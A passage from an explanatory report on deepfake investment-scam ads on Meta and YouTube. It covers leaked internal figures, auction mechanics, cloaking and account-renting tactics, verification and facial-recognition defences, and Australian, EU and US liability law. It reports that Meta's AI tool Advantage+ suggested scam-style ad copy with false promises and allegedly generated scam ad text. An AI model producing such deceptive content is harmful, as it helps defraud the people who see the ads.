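The example in the entry's description involved a hacked Facebook account rather than an advertisement. The account belonged to a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force, and the hacker used it to boast of cryptocurrency profits. Mike Lavery, a former army officer who trusted her, lost C$40,000. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline. Meta's staff call this an "organic" scam, meaning that nobody paid to promote it, so the case shows how Meta handled complaints but not how it sold advertising. The database later added a closer match, an article about Wayne Luxon from Somerset, who lost £140,000 after seeing a deepfake of the British consumer journalist Martin Lewis on Facebook.

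### What Reuters found, and what Meta replied

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, answered most of the findings.

| Finding from the internal documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Staff projected that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of 2024 revenue, or $16 billion | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and the true figure was lower, but Meta gave no new one |
| Users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which earned about $7 billion a year | No specific reply; the documents as a whole gave "a selective view" |
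| Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged other likely scammers more | Higher prices made suspects less competitive; in tests, scam reports fell and so, slightly, did advertising revenue |
| In early 2025 the team vetting advertisers could not take action that cost more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
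| Meta disbanded a team that had halved the share of banned advertising from China | The team was always temporary, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had asked for greater efforts everywhere |
| Staff copied regulators' searches of Meta's public advertisement archive and deleted the scams they found | Those deletions also removed the advertisements from the platforms |
| Meta would verify every advertiser only where the law required it | Verification is "not a silver bullet", and Meta was not trying to stall regulation |

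The $16 billion includes revenue from advertising for illegal gambling, sexual services and banned medical products, as well as scams. The $7 billion comes only from advertisements with clear signs of fraud. The 15 billion is the number of times people saw such advertisements, so a single advertisement could account for thousands. Together, the $7 billion and 15 billion estimates imply that Meta earned about $1.28 per thousand showings.

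Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from advertisements that its staff described as carrying "higher legal risk". These include fake endorsements, imitations of well-known brands and other deceptive offers. The share from deepfakes of politicians is unknown.

The 95% threshold let many probable fraudsters keep advertising. If the software rated each of 100 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudulent, and its estimates were accurate, about 90 of them would be frauds, but Meta would have let all 100 continue at a higher price. A high threshold protects honest businesses from wrongful bans, but a platform can also pause a suspect advertisement or ask for identity documents, which harms an honest business much less than a ban.

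A small advertiser could be flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, according to a 2024 document. Some big spenders kept their accounts after more than 500 strikes.

Meta's staff concluded that some scams didn't break its rules. In April 2025, staff found that an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister had run $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam advertisements. "Current policies would not flag this account!" they noted. Stone said Meta removed the advertisements for other reasons. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff concluded that only 23% violated its policies, so better detection software would not have helped with the rest.

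### How an auction can favour a scam

Meta and Google sell most of their advertising through automatic auctions held just before a page or video loads. Put simply, the software multiplies the amount an advertiser will pay for a result, such as a completed contact form, by the estimated chance that this viewer will produce it, and adjusts for the advertisement's quality. An advertiser can therefore win without making the highest bid.

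An honest broker might offer $30 for each completed form and a scammer $60. If the software expects one viewer in a thousand to fill in either form, the broker's advertisement is worth 3 cents per showing and the scammer's is worth 6 cents, so the scammer wins the slot.

Scammers can afford to bid high for advertisements. The call centre in Tbilisi paid marketers around $1,350 for each Swede who became a paying client, and about one in 14 of all people who registered did so. If the same proportion held for Swedes, a marketer could spend about $96 on each registration before losing money, which is more than most honest businesses earn from a name and a telephone number.

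Meta's "penalty bids" were supposed to offset this advantage. If Meta counted only half of the scammer's $60, the two advertisements would tie. But a scammer who can afford $96 could raise the bid and win anyway, and Meta would then earn more from the same advertisement. According to Reuters, Meta expected to sell fewer scam advertisements but to make more from those it sold. The size of the real penalty is not public, so outsiders can't work out how many scammers it would price out.

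The software estimates how likely a person is to respond to an advertisement based on what that person has done before. When somebody clicks on an investment scam, the software raises its estimate for similar advertisements, which then win more of the auctions to be shown to that person. Meta's staff noted that people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them.

This can happen without anybody at Meta intending it. The software only has to learn which people respond to which advertisements. Fraudsters can choose a country and let the platform look for people who click, so they don't need a list of trusting people with savings.

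### How scams pass the checks

Platforms check an advertisement partly by visiting the page it links to, and scammers use cloaking to show the checkers a different page. The scammer's website checks each visitor's internet address, which usually reveals the country and may reveal that the visit comes from a company's computers rather than a home. It can also check the type of device and whether the visitor arrived by clicking the advertisement. The site then shows the scam to probable victims and a harmless page, perhaps a cookery blog, to anyone who is probably a checker. The Australian share scammers whom Group-IB investigated sorted visitors by country in this way.

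Scammers can also link an advertisement to a harmless page, then replace that page once the platform has approved the advertisement. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found technology firms in China selling tools that disguised fraudulent advertisements and hid who was behind them.

A checker who watched the fake Cook advertisement would have seen a Premier promising a 48-fold return in a month, because cloaking can hide a website but not the content of a video. No published account explains how the advertisement passed Google's checks, or whether a person watched it before it ran.

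A scammer also needs an account that the platform trusts. They can steal one, as the hacker did with the Canadian recruiter's, or create accounts in bulk and let them age, because an old account looks less suspicious than a new one. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts created in Pakistan. Meta believes their owners were probably storing them for later use.

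Scammers can also rent an account. Chinese companies cannot easily use Facebook themselves, so Meta sells them advertising through 11 large agencies, some of which let smaller firms use their accounts. Meta gave these agencies' advertisements extra protection by leaving up any that its software flagged until a person had reviewed them, which could take days or never happen.

Horwitz tested this route in November 2025. He paid three smaller agencies $30 or less each to set up accounts, and none objected when he gave his real name and told them he wanted to break Meta's rules. In his advertisements, he asked whether people wanted a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's software approved the advertisements, and they reached more than 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. More than three dozen people contacted him, and he told them he was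 a reporter.

Meta's AI tool Advantage+ also suggested ten new versions of the advertisement. One began, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady weekly income from a "proven system". Horwitz rejected the suggestions because they made false claims.

This was one small test, with a planned budget of about $300 and no deepfake or famous face. In an earlier attempt through an ordinary account, by contrast, Horwitz found that Meta's systems often shut down flagged advertisements immediately when the advertiser had no agency behind it. After Reuters presented its evidence, Meta deleted its public directory of agency partners and said it was reviewing the programme.

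Scammers have used the same kind of advertising for share scams like the Swedish one. In March 2025, American prosecutors said the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a fraud that used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to draw people into WhatsApp groups. Supposed advisers in the groups persuaded them to buy a Chinese stock at inflated prices. Stone said Meta cooperated and removed thousands of accounts.

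### Why a removed advertisement comes back

Trish Blake's "whack-a-mole" comparison is accurate because fraudsters still have the video, the website template and the call centre after an advertisement is removed. They need only a new account, and Meta asks most advertisers for little more than an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. Unless Meta verifies those details, a banned advertiser can sign up again.

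The fraudsters also make many copies from the start. SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026) describes how complaints in 2025 from Debunk.org, a Lithuanian centre that studies disinformation, led Meta to take down 26,255 Facebook pages linked to fraud, illegal gambling and the impersonation of public authorities. Debunk.org estimated that those pages had run about 5.9 million advertisements, an average of about 225 each. Reporting a single advertisement may therefore leave hundreds of others running.

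### Whether the defences work

Advertiser verification is the measure with the strongest evidence. A platform asks advertisers to prove their identity, so that a banned fraudster can't simply return under another invented name. In Taiwan and Singapore, where Meta had to verify advertisers, it found in tests that scam advertisements fell immediately by as much as 29%.

Taiwan's government reported a much larger fall over the following year, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for identity impersonation. The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict, because Meta measured only the immediate effect of verification. Taiwan's figures also reflect other measures, as the government had begun scanning advertisements with its own AI system, opened a complaints portal and fined Meta.

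When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same advertisements more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. Staff concluded that unless Meta verified advertisers worldwide, it would mostly be moving the scams to other countries. They estimated that worldwide verification would cost about $2 billion to set up and up to 4.8% of revenue, and that Meta could introduce verification in any country in under six weeks.

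Meta (2026) announced in March that verified advertisers would provide 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The rest would come from low-risk businesses "like your local ice cream shop". But a target based on revenue can leave many small advertisers unverified. Meta's revenue in 2025 was more than $200 billion, almost all from advertising, so the remaining 10% would be roughly $20 billion, more than the $16 billion its staff had once attributed to scams and banned goods together. The target will help only if Meta correctly judges which advertisers are low-risk. By early December, Meta did not appear to have announced that it had reached the target.

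Google began introducing verification for all advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. The deepfake advertisement of Cook still ran on YouTube that November. Its buyer may have been unverified, or may have used false documents or somebody else's account. Propellerfish found that fraudsters used AI to forge documents for Meta's checks.

Even so, Google's approach seems to have made scams somewhat harder to advertise. In an internal review of forums where fraudsters discuss their work, Meta's staff concluded in April 2025 that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. Propellerfish reported that Google required thorough identity checks and that would-be abusers saw Meta's enforcement as inconsistent. Neither comparison measured how many scams people saw.

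Meta began testing facial recognition against fake endorsements in October 2024, three years after it shut down an earlier face-recognition system, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to Meta's *Testing new ways to combat scams*, when the company suspects that an advertisement is a scam containing a public figure's face, software compares the face with the person's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures.

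A match identifies the person shown but doesn't establish whether the advertisement is genuine, since celebrities also appear in real advertising. The comparison takes place only if the first check finds something suspicious. A deepfake doesn't necessarily prevent a match, because a fake of Mellqvist must resemble the real person to be convincing.

No published test shows how often the system succeeds. In the best-documented individual case, enrolling Martin Wolf did not stop the fakes of him. OECD's *Meta's AI Fails to Block Deepfake Scam Ads Targeting Polish Businessman* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that in August 2026 advertisements misusing the faces of the businessman Rafał Brzoska and his wife also persisted, despite court orders.

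YouTube's equivalent, likeness detection, became available to creators in its partner programme in October 2025, a few weeks before the fake Cook appeared. Creators must enrol with an identity document and a short video of their face. Software then looks for that face in uploaded videos, and the creator must review the matches and can ask YouTube to remove a fake. No figures have come to light on how many scam advertisements the tool has stopped, and nothing on record suggests that Cook was enrolled.

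Meta's Ad Library, opened in 2018, lets anyone search the advertisements on its platforms by keyword. Google also has an archive, but without the same kind of keyword search, according to Reuters. These archives let journalists and regulators find scam advertisements that the platforms never showed them, but are less reliable for measuring how common scams are.

In Japan in 2024, Meta's staff identified the celebrity names and other terms that people used to look for scams in the library. They repeatedly searched for those terms and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent. Eventually they found none for days at a time. As Stone said, these deletions removed real scams from the platforms. But staff had concentrated on the advertisements that regulators were most likely to find, so a search that found no scams was little evidence about advertisements that used other words. Meta later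 used the tactic in other countries, including Australia and Thailand.

Debunk.org was a "trusted flagger" under European law, so platforms had to give its complaints priority. Ordinary users have had less success. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. The staff aimed to reduce that share to 75%. These figures don't cover complaints about advertisements.

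In the second half of 2024, Meta's anti-fraud team for China cut scams and other banned advertising from 19% to 9% of the company's revenue from China. After Meta disbanded the team and resumed accepting new Chinese advertising agencies, the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Other things may have changed too, but the fall and rebound suggest that the amount of fraud on a platform depends heavily on how hard the company tries to stop it.

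### What the removal figures can prove

Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anybody reported them, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The company also removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres. In the first half of 2026, a joint operation between Meta, the American and Thai authorities and other companies led to 63 arrests and the removal of 1.4 million "assets", which can include accounts, pages and groups.

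The trade site PPC Land reports that Google suspended 39 million advertiser accounts in 2024, about three times as many as in 2023. That total covers Google's whole advertising business, so it doesn't show how many investment scam advertisements ran on YouTube.

These removal totals can rise because a platform has improved its checks or because fraudsters are placing more advertisements. Outsiders would need to know how many scam advertisements people saw before Meta or Google removed them to tell which, and neither company's totals include that.

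Meta's 92% covers advertisements removed before anybody reported them, but thousands of people could have watched a fake minister in one of them before Meta removed it. The other 8% comes to about 12.7 million advertisements. Debunk.org's estimate of 5.9 million is nearly half of that, although Meta may have counted some of those in the 92%, because the complaints were about pages rather than individual advertisements.

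Stone also pointed to a 58% fall in user reports of scam advertisements over 18 months. Fewer reports may mean fewer scams, but people also stop reporting if the process is difficult or nothing happens, and it isn't possible to tell from Meta's figures which explains the fall.

Outside tests suggest that some of the advertisements that get through screening are easy to find. Mantzarlis's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (2026) audited advertisements for apps that make fake nude images and found that many came from easily detectable repeat offenders. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 such advertisements and sent legal letters to 46 companies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Grandma got her gun* (October 2026) reported that scam advertisements for fake gun permits had reached millions of people, often older Americans and veterans,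 with the help of AI-generated material.

The two studies show that Meta can remove a very large number of advertisements and still leave obvious ones running. Neither study covered investment scams or measured what share of all scams Meta missed.

### What the companies said about these particular fakes

There is no known explanation from Google about the deepfake of Cook, and no known record of the company removing the advertisement before the complaint to Consumer Protection.

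Meta's response to most of the Facebook cases is also unclear. No public response from the company has surfaced on the fakes of Pierrakakis, Abela, Mellqvist, Mårder or the Thai presenters. Nobody has reported whether Facebook removed the first Thai video or the fraudsters stopped using it. The published accounts don't identify the platform that carried the fakes of the Cypriot President and Guernsey's chief minister.

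Wolf and Varoufakis got further when they complained about fakes of themselves, though the removals didn't last. Both men are well known and could put pressure on the company by writing about what happened. A victim who paid after seeing such a video would have had no similar leverage.

### The position in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission gave its preliminary view that Meta's defences were inadequate. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists AI-generated impersonations of public figures in investment advertisements among the tactics that Meta had not properly assessed. Investigators found that millions of scam advertisements had been shown billions of times in the European Union. They also concluded that Meta had failed to detect fake accounts created to post such advertisements in bulk, and that its reporting tools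 were inadequate. The finding about reporting tools is another reason to be cautious about the fall in user reports.

The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its advertisements, train its human reviewers better, make it easier to report many scams at once, and exchange warnings with banks. A bank that had been warned about the websites the advertisements led to might recognise a suspicious payment to a fake trading platform before it went through.

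Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). It said it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams and 159 million advertisements "in the last year alone". The account total had grown since March, but the advertisement total was the same one Meta had already given for 2025. In March Meta had promised fuller data on scams in later reports, but the overview of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of 2026 contains no count of scam advertisements.

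## Who must stop the advertisements and who pays: laws and lawsuits

Most people who send money to a scammer after seeing a fake endorsement bear the loss themselves. In December 2026 neither Australia nor the European Union gave them an automatic refund, though both were preparing laws that would move some of the cost onto banks and platforms. In the United States, investors and people whose faces scammers had used were suing Meta for compensation, with little success so far.

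### Australia: duties from March 2027

Australia's Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. The law requires banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. According to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, most of these duties begin on 31 March 2027, and more should follow by the end of that year. They were not yet in force when the fake Roger Cook appeared on YouTube in November 2025.

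Companies will have to take "reasonable steps", as the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth explains in *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). Codes for each industry are supposed to define that phrase more precisely. The government designated the three industries on 22 May 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026), and then consulted on draft codes. It was still working on them in August.

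The Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026* (2026) also covers some instant messaging services, which matters for share scams because the organisers do most of their persuading on WhatsApp. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, notes that smaller services may fall outside the law because the draft rules contain thresholds and exemptions.

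The competition regulator, the ACCC, will supervise the platforms, while ASIC supervises the banks and a third regulator supervises the telephone companies. A court can fine a company more than A$50 million for the most serious breaches, and the maximum rises with the company's turnover.

From March, the ACCC will be able to examine whether a platform covered by the law had reasonable checks before anyone complained. A single deepfake that got past those checks would not prove they were inadequate.

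Victims will be able to complain about social networks, telephone companies and banks to one free service, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), even if the same scam involved all three. The law also allows victims to sue for damages, according to an explanatory statement from the Australian Treasury (2026). Either way, victims recover money only if a company failed in its duties.

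If several companies failed, somebody has to divide the loss among them. In September, AFCA and the telecommunications ombudsman agreed on how to handle complaints, and Libatique (2026) wrote in *AFCA-TIO agreement puts cross-sector scam liability in focus* that the new system could change how companies share losses. In October, ASIC was still consulting on its guidance for overseeing AFCA, as Martin (2026) reported in *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*.

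Critics doubt that victims will find this easy. *The 2026 Status of the Australian Scam Prevention Framework* (2026), a paper by the fraud-detection software vendor NICE Actimize, cites a submission by consumer groups and objects that businesses certify their own compliance and that "reasonable steps" is vague. An opinion article in Independent Australia, *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement*, argues that other countries do more to repay victims.

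### The European Union: one law for platforms, another for payments

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024 and covers platforms in Sweden, Cyprus, Malta and Greece. A platform must give users an easy way to report illegal content, including attempted fraud, and must deal first with reports from trusted flaggers such as Debunk.org. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risk that their design helps illegal content spread.

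A platform is not liable for a user's fraudulent advertisement until it knows about the advertisement, and must then act quickly. The European Commission can fine one of the largest platforms up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, whose revenue was about $201 billion in 2025, the maximum would be roughly $12 billion. The Commission's finding against Meta on 3 December 2026 was preliminary and carried no fine. A fine would not go to victims. They can claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act, but they would have to prove in court that the breach caused their losses.

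A separate directive from 2015 covers payments and protects people when someone else takes money from their account without permission. On 15 October 2026 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a Polish woman who had entered her bank login on a fake page, which let a thief transfer about €700. The bank had to refund her by the end of the next business day even if it thought she had been grossly negligent, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026). It could try to recover the money from her later, but would have to prove the negligence. A bank can refuse an immediate refund only if it has good reason to suspect the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities.

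None of this helps people who make the transfer themselves, as most victims of fake trading platforms do. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which the Parliament's *Payment services deal* presents as a defence against fraud. The agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026) acknowledges that manipulation has blurred the line between authorised and unauthorised payments. But it rejects a requirement to refund every fraud, on the grounds that this would cost banks too much and make customers less careful.

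It gives consumers a narrower right to recover the full amount if a fraudster posed as their own bank and misused, for instance, the bank's telephone number or website. Consumers must report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police, and they lose the right if they were grossly negligent.

The regulation also makes platforms liable for some fraud losses. If a platform leaves fraudulent content online after someone reports it, and a bank refunds a customer deceived by that content, the platform must repay the bank, according to the law firm Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough*.

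The largest platforms will also have to ask anyone advertising regulated financial services for proof of authorisation, such as a registration number, before running the advertisement. They must make their best efforts to check the proof with automated tools, perhaps against public registers. They do not have to monitor all advertising or investigate whether advertisers are telling the truth. A scammer could therefore submit a real firm's number, or present the offer as a news story.

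The regulation was not yet law on 2 November, when Berryman (2026) checked its progress in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. The Council had adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, but Parliament still had to hold its second reading. The general rules take effect 21 months after the regulation enters into force, according to the software vendor Finologee. Even if Parliament finishes early in 2027, the rules are unlikely to apply before late 2028.

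### A saver in Cyprus and a saver in Sweden

Suppose a woman in Cyprus saw a deepfake of President Christodoulides on Facebook in December 2025 and transferred €12,000 from her bank account to a fake trading platform. The fraudsters owe her all of it, but she probably can't find them. The next table compares the ways she might recover the money from her bank.

| Reason for a refund | Rules in December 2025 | Agreed new rules | Does it fit her case? |
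|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else made the payment | Refund at once | Refund, but the bank may investigate first if it suspects fraud or gross negligence | No, she made it herself |
| The fraudster posed as her bank | No specific right | Full refund, with exceptions | No, he posed as the President |
| The bank failed to check the recipient's name against the account number | Refund if that failure misdirected the payment | Refund if the failure caused the loss | Only if the check went wrong |
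| The bank cannot show that it monitored the payment for fraud | No specific right | Refund, at least for card payments | Possibly |

The first row includes one change that is worse for customers. Under the October judgment, a bank must pay first and argue about negligence afterwards, but the new text gives the bank up to 15 business days to investigate if it has objective reasons for suspicion.

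The name check would probably not protect her either. If she typed "President's Investment Fund" and the account belonged to somebody else, the bank should warn her. But the adviser could give her the account holder's real name or persuade her to ignore the warning.

Her best claim under the new rules may be the last one. *The monitoring you have to prove* (Berryman, 2026) explains that a card issuer would have to refund a payment if it could not show the customer that its fraud monitoring had run. Berryman discusses cards, but the victim paid by bank transfer. Banks will also have to contact a customer before completing a payment they have good reason to suspect, except for instant transfers, which must arrive within ten seconds. Under the rules, a payment is not suspicious merely because it is unusual, so a first transfer of €12,000 might still go through.

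In several of the cases, a false adviser used AnyDesk to control the victim's computer. If the adviser had entered and approved the €12,000 transfer himself, the victim could argue that she never authorised it, and the bank might owe her the money at once. National courts and complaints bodies can sometimes make a bank pay part of a loss, as one did for the Maltese man who lost about €70,000.

Suppose another user had reported the fake President advertisement to Facebook a week before she saw it, and Meta had left it online. Under the Digital Services Act, she could claim that Meta's failure to act caused her loss. The new payment rules would not help her, because they would make Meta owe money to a bank that had refunded her, and her bank has no general duty to do so. Her legal position would have been better if the same reported advertisement had led to a fraudster posing as her bank, because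 the bank would then have refunded her and might have reclaimed the €12,000 from Meta.

A Swedish saver who followed a tip from the fake Gabriel Mellqvist has even less to claim. Say she spent 100,000 kronor, about the average loss, on a real share through her ordinary broker. She authorised the payment, the money reached the right company, and the broker bought what she had ordered. Under payment law, the purchase was successful, even though the share then crashed.

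European law requires her broker to report suspected market manipulation to Finansinspektionen, but the broker doesn't have to cover her losses. The new check on advertisers may also miss the scam, because the advertisement can offer a free discussion group rather than a financial service. Her remaining options are a claim against the organisers or an uncertain one against the platform.

### The American shield for platforms

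Scammers used the likeness of Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining magnate, in Facebook advertisements for fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes. He sued Meta in California and has got further than most people who sue the company over fake endorsements. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1260*, from the February 2026 batch, also involves his likeness.

His main obstacle is Section 230, a provision of a 1996 American law. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else has posted, which blocks many claims for damages. Unlike the European rule, it can protect a platform even after somebody has reported the content. But a platform loses this protection for material it helped create if its contribution is part of what makes the material illegal.

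In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss Forrest's case, which allowed Forrest to try to prove that Meta had been negligent in allowing the advertisements, as Stempel reported in *Meta must face Australian billionaire Forrest’s US lawsuit*. Pitts held that the case could not be dismissed under Section 230 at that stage, because whether Meta's tools had helped to create the advertisements was a question of fact. He has not found Meta liable. By June 2026 the two sides were exchanging evidence, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

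Judges in the same federal court district have since ruled on several suits over pump-and-dump advertisements.

| Case | Who sued Meta | What the judge decided |
|---|---|---|
| Suddeth, March 2026 | People whose likenesses scammers used | Section 230 blocks the claim |
| Bouck, March 2026 | Investors in China Liberal Education | Section 230 does not block it at this stage |
| Bouck, June 2026 | The same investors | Federal securities law blocks it |
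| Daigneau and Irving, July 2026 | Investors in Ostin and Jayud | Federal securities law blocks both |

Judge Richard Seeborg issued the first two decisions on the same day. They differed because of what Meta's software had allegedly done in each case. In Suddeth, the claimants complained that Meta's algorithms had shown the advertisements to more people. Seeborg called such tools "content neutral on their own", because the scammers had chosen whose faces to use and what lies to tell. He dismissed the complaint but allowed the claimants to revise it, according to the legal blog The D&O Diary.

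The Bouck investors had bought shares in China Liberal, the Chinese company at the centre of the fraud. The FBI seized $214 million from the fraud's promoters. Some of the advertisements used the television investor Kevin O'Leary, according to the Tushnet blog post *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). Others used Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, and promised daily returns of 30% to 40%. The investors put their losses at more than $300 million.

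They alleged that Advantage+ Creative, Meta's AI tool for advertisers, had generated text and images for the scam. Seeborg reasoned that, if this was true, the resulting words were Meta's own creation, even though the scammers had supplied the idea. A claimant therefore has to show more than that Meta delivered a deepfake to the right audience, because it also matters who wrote the promise in the ad's text.

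Meta argued that software had reviewed the advertisements, so no person had noticed that they looked fraudulent. Seeborg found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to leave the first check to software. Law professor Eric Goldman (2026) criticised Seeborg in his blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* for moving too quickly past the hard question of when a company "knows" something that only its machines have examined. Goldman regards the Forrest and Bouck rulings as outliers. The appeals court for California has repeatedly rejected attempts to get around Section 230 by pointing to algorithms.

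Claims based on a broken promise have had mixed results. In 2024 the same appeals court ruled that Section 230 does not block a claim that Meta broke a contractual promise to act against scam advertisements, according to California Insider's *Court Rules Meta Must Face Lawsuit Over Fraudulent Ads*. But in the Bouck case, Seeborg found no such promise in Meta's terms of service, only a statement of what the company hoped to do.

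### How the investors won the first argument and lost the case

The Bouck investors lost on 11 June as a result of their success in March. A 1998 law, SLUSA, bars large state-law class actions that allege lies in connection with buying or selling shares on a national exchange. Congress wanted investors to bring such cases under federal securities law, which has stricter requirements.

The investors had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta helped write the false advertisements. In his June 2026 order in *Bouck v. Meta*, Judge Seeborg of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Meta's response that this argument made it a case about false statements that led people to buy shares. The investors replied that the advertisements had only brought them into the chat groups, where other people persuaded them to buy. Seeborg concluded that, if so, Meta's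 words had not mattered enough for the claims to succeed.

A federal securities claim remains possible, though Goldman expects it to face serious difficulties. The Supreme Court has ruled that private investors cannot sue someone under the main federal securities law for merely helping another person's fraud.

Two further suits, one from November 2025 over Ostin Technology and one from February 2026 over Jayud Global Logistics, failed for the same reason. The plaintiffs in the second alleged that Meta had knowingly let the scammers advertise, according to *Meta Allows Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, New Suit Says* (Perera, 2026). In April, Meta denied knowing about the advertisements, according to Law360's *Irving et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

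Judge William Orrick dismissed both class actions against Meta on 17 July. The investors claimed losses of roughly $30 million, and he left them free to try again, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks' *Meta beats two class actions blaming its scam ads* (2026). They appealed instead, as Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026) reported in August.

SLUSA should be less of a problem for Forrest, who is suing alone over the use of his likeness rather than with a large group of shareholders. American victims of a fake trading platform might also avoid it, because nobody sold them a real share, but they would still have to overcome Section 230.

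### The suit against Ostin itself

Other Ostin shareholders sued the company but not Meta. Seven people from six countries filed the case in New York on 16 February 2026 against Ostin, a Chinese display manufacturer, and nine of its officers and directors. They allege that insiders secretly placed about 80 million shares, roughly three-quarters of the total, with at least fifteen associates at an average of six cents a share. From 11 May 2025, promoters used the names and photographs of real financial advisers to draw people into WhatsApp groups.

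The alleged scheme also used deepfakes in sponsored Facebook and Instagram advertisements. InvestmentNews' *Shareholders accuse Ostin Technology of deepfake-driven $950M pump-and-dump scheme* (2026) lists Goldman Sachs strategist David Kostin, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta owns both platforms, among the people impersonated.

Ostin's share price rose from $0.78 in mid-April to $9.40 in late June, while the company was losing money. On 26 June the price fell to $0.55. Promoters had told many investors to hold their shares until 4 July.

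The $950 million in the headline is the fall in the value of all Ostin's shares. If insiders' associates held most of those shares, much of that sum was never outside investors' money. The associates allegedly took in more than $110 million, which is a better measure of what investors paid them. The shareholders say they have been in contact with more than 235 victims, some of whom lost over $820,000.

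The *Ostin Technology complaint* (2026) relies on federal securities law, so SLUSA does not bar it. The shareholders also seek triple damages under a federal racketeering law. American prosecutors have separately charged Ostin's co-chief executive and a financial adviser with fraud. The shareholders have clearer targets than the people suing Meta, but may struggle to collect money that the defendants have allegedly moved to Hong Kong.

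### The argument over who should pay

Meta argues in the American cases that the scammers created the fraud and that it did not know about their advertisements. A wider argument for Section 230 is that if every false advertisement could lead to a lawsuit, platforms would have reason to turn away small or unfamiliar advertisers, including honest ones. European lawmakers accepted part of this reasoning when they declined to make platforms monitor everything they carry.

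The Consumer Federation of America is suing Meta in Washington for allegedly misleading people about how safe its platforms are. Winters, who writes for the federation, says Meta has asked the court to dismiss the case, citing Section 230 and, again, the terms that every Facebook user accepts.

Banks reply that they are paying for a problem that starts elsewhere. At Lloyds, a large British bank, 68% of the frauds customers report begin on Meta's platforms, American Banker reported. The bank has an interest in blaming Meta, and the percentage is based on the number of reports rather than the money lost, so a fake concert ticket counts the same as a lost pension. The Federal Trade Commission has less at stake. According to its 2025 figures, cited by American Banker, Americans reported losing $2.1 billion to scammers who reached them through social media, more than through any other route.

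Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026 on behalf of the public. It wants the court to return money to victims, impose penalties and stop some of Meta's advertising practices. The county relies heavily on the internal documents that Reuters revealed. Its strongest argument is that Meta has an incentive to run fraudulent advertisements because it earns money from them.

The European objection to general refunds is that they would make customers careless. That objection has some merit when a bank gives a clear warning and the customer pays anyway, but it applies less to most of the people in these cases. They thought they were making a profit, and had no reason to rely on a refund for a fraud they didn't know about.

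Bank refunds and platform liability would also help different victims. The Swedish saver needs a claim against the platform, because neither her bank nor her broker made a mistake. The Maltese woman who gave a courier most of her savings in cash also needs one. Anyone who pays by bank transfer knows which bank to ask for a refund, but a victim can sue a platform only if someone can establish where the advertisement ran. No published account identifies the platform that carried the fake President of Cyprus.

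## Whether the cases show fraud on an industrial scale

"Industrial" can mean that there are a great many frauds, that scammers produce them cheaply from reusable parts, or that victims lose enormous sums. When Daniel Atherton wrote of an "industrial fraud stack" in February 2026, he meant production from reusable parts, and the evidence for that is good. Headline writers then applied the word to the number of frauds, which nobody has measured. Losses to investment fraud are enormous, but victims' complaints link only a small part of them to AI.

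### Counting the records

The best-known count is by Simon Mylius, an MIT researcher whom The Guardian interviewed about the February analysis. He calculates that "frauds, scams and targeted manipulation" made up the largest share of the AI Incident Database's incidents in 11 of the previous 12 months, according to the Irish Examiner's reprint of the article, *AI experts say deepfakes now at 'industrial' scale*.

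The largest category can still be a modest share of the records. Scams came first in the batch the database added from February to April 2026, with 22 of 109 records, about a fifth. Mylius's category also covers much more than fake investment advice, since "targeted manipulation" need not involve money.

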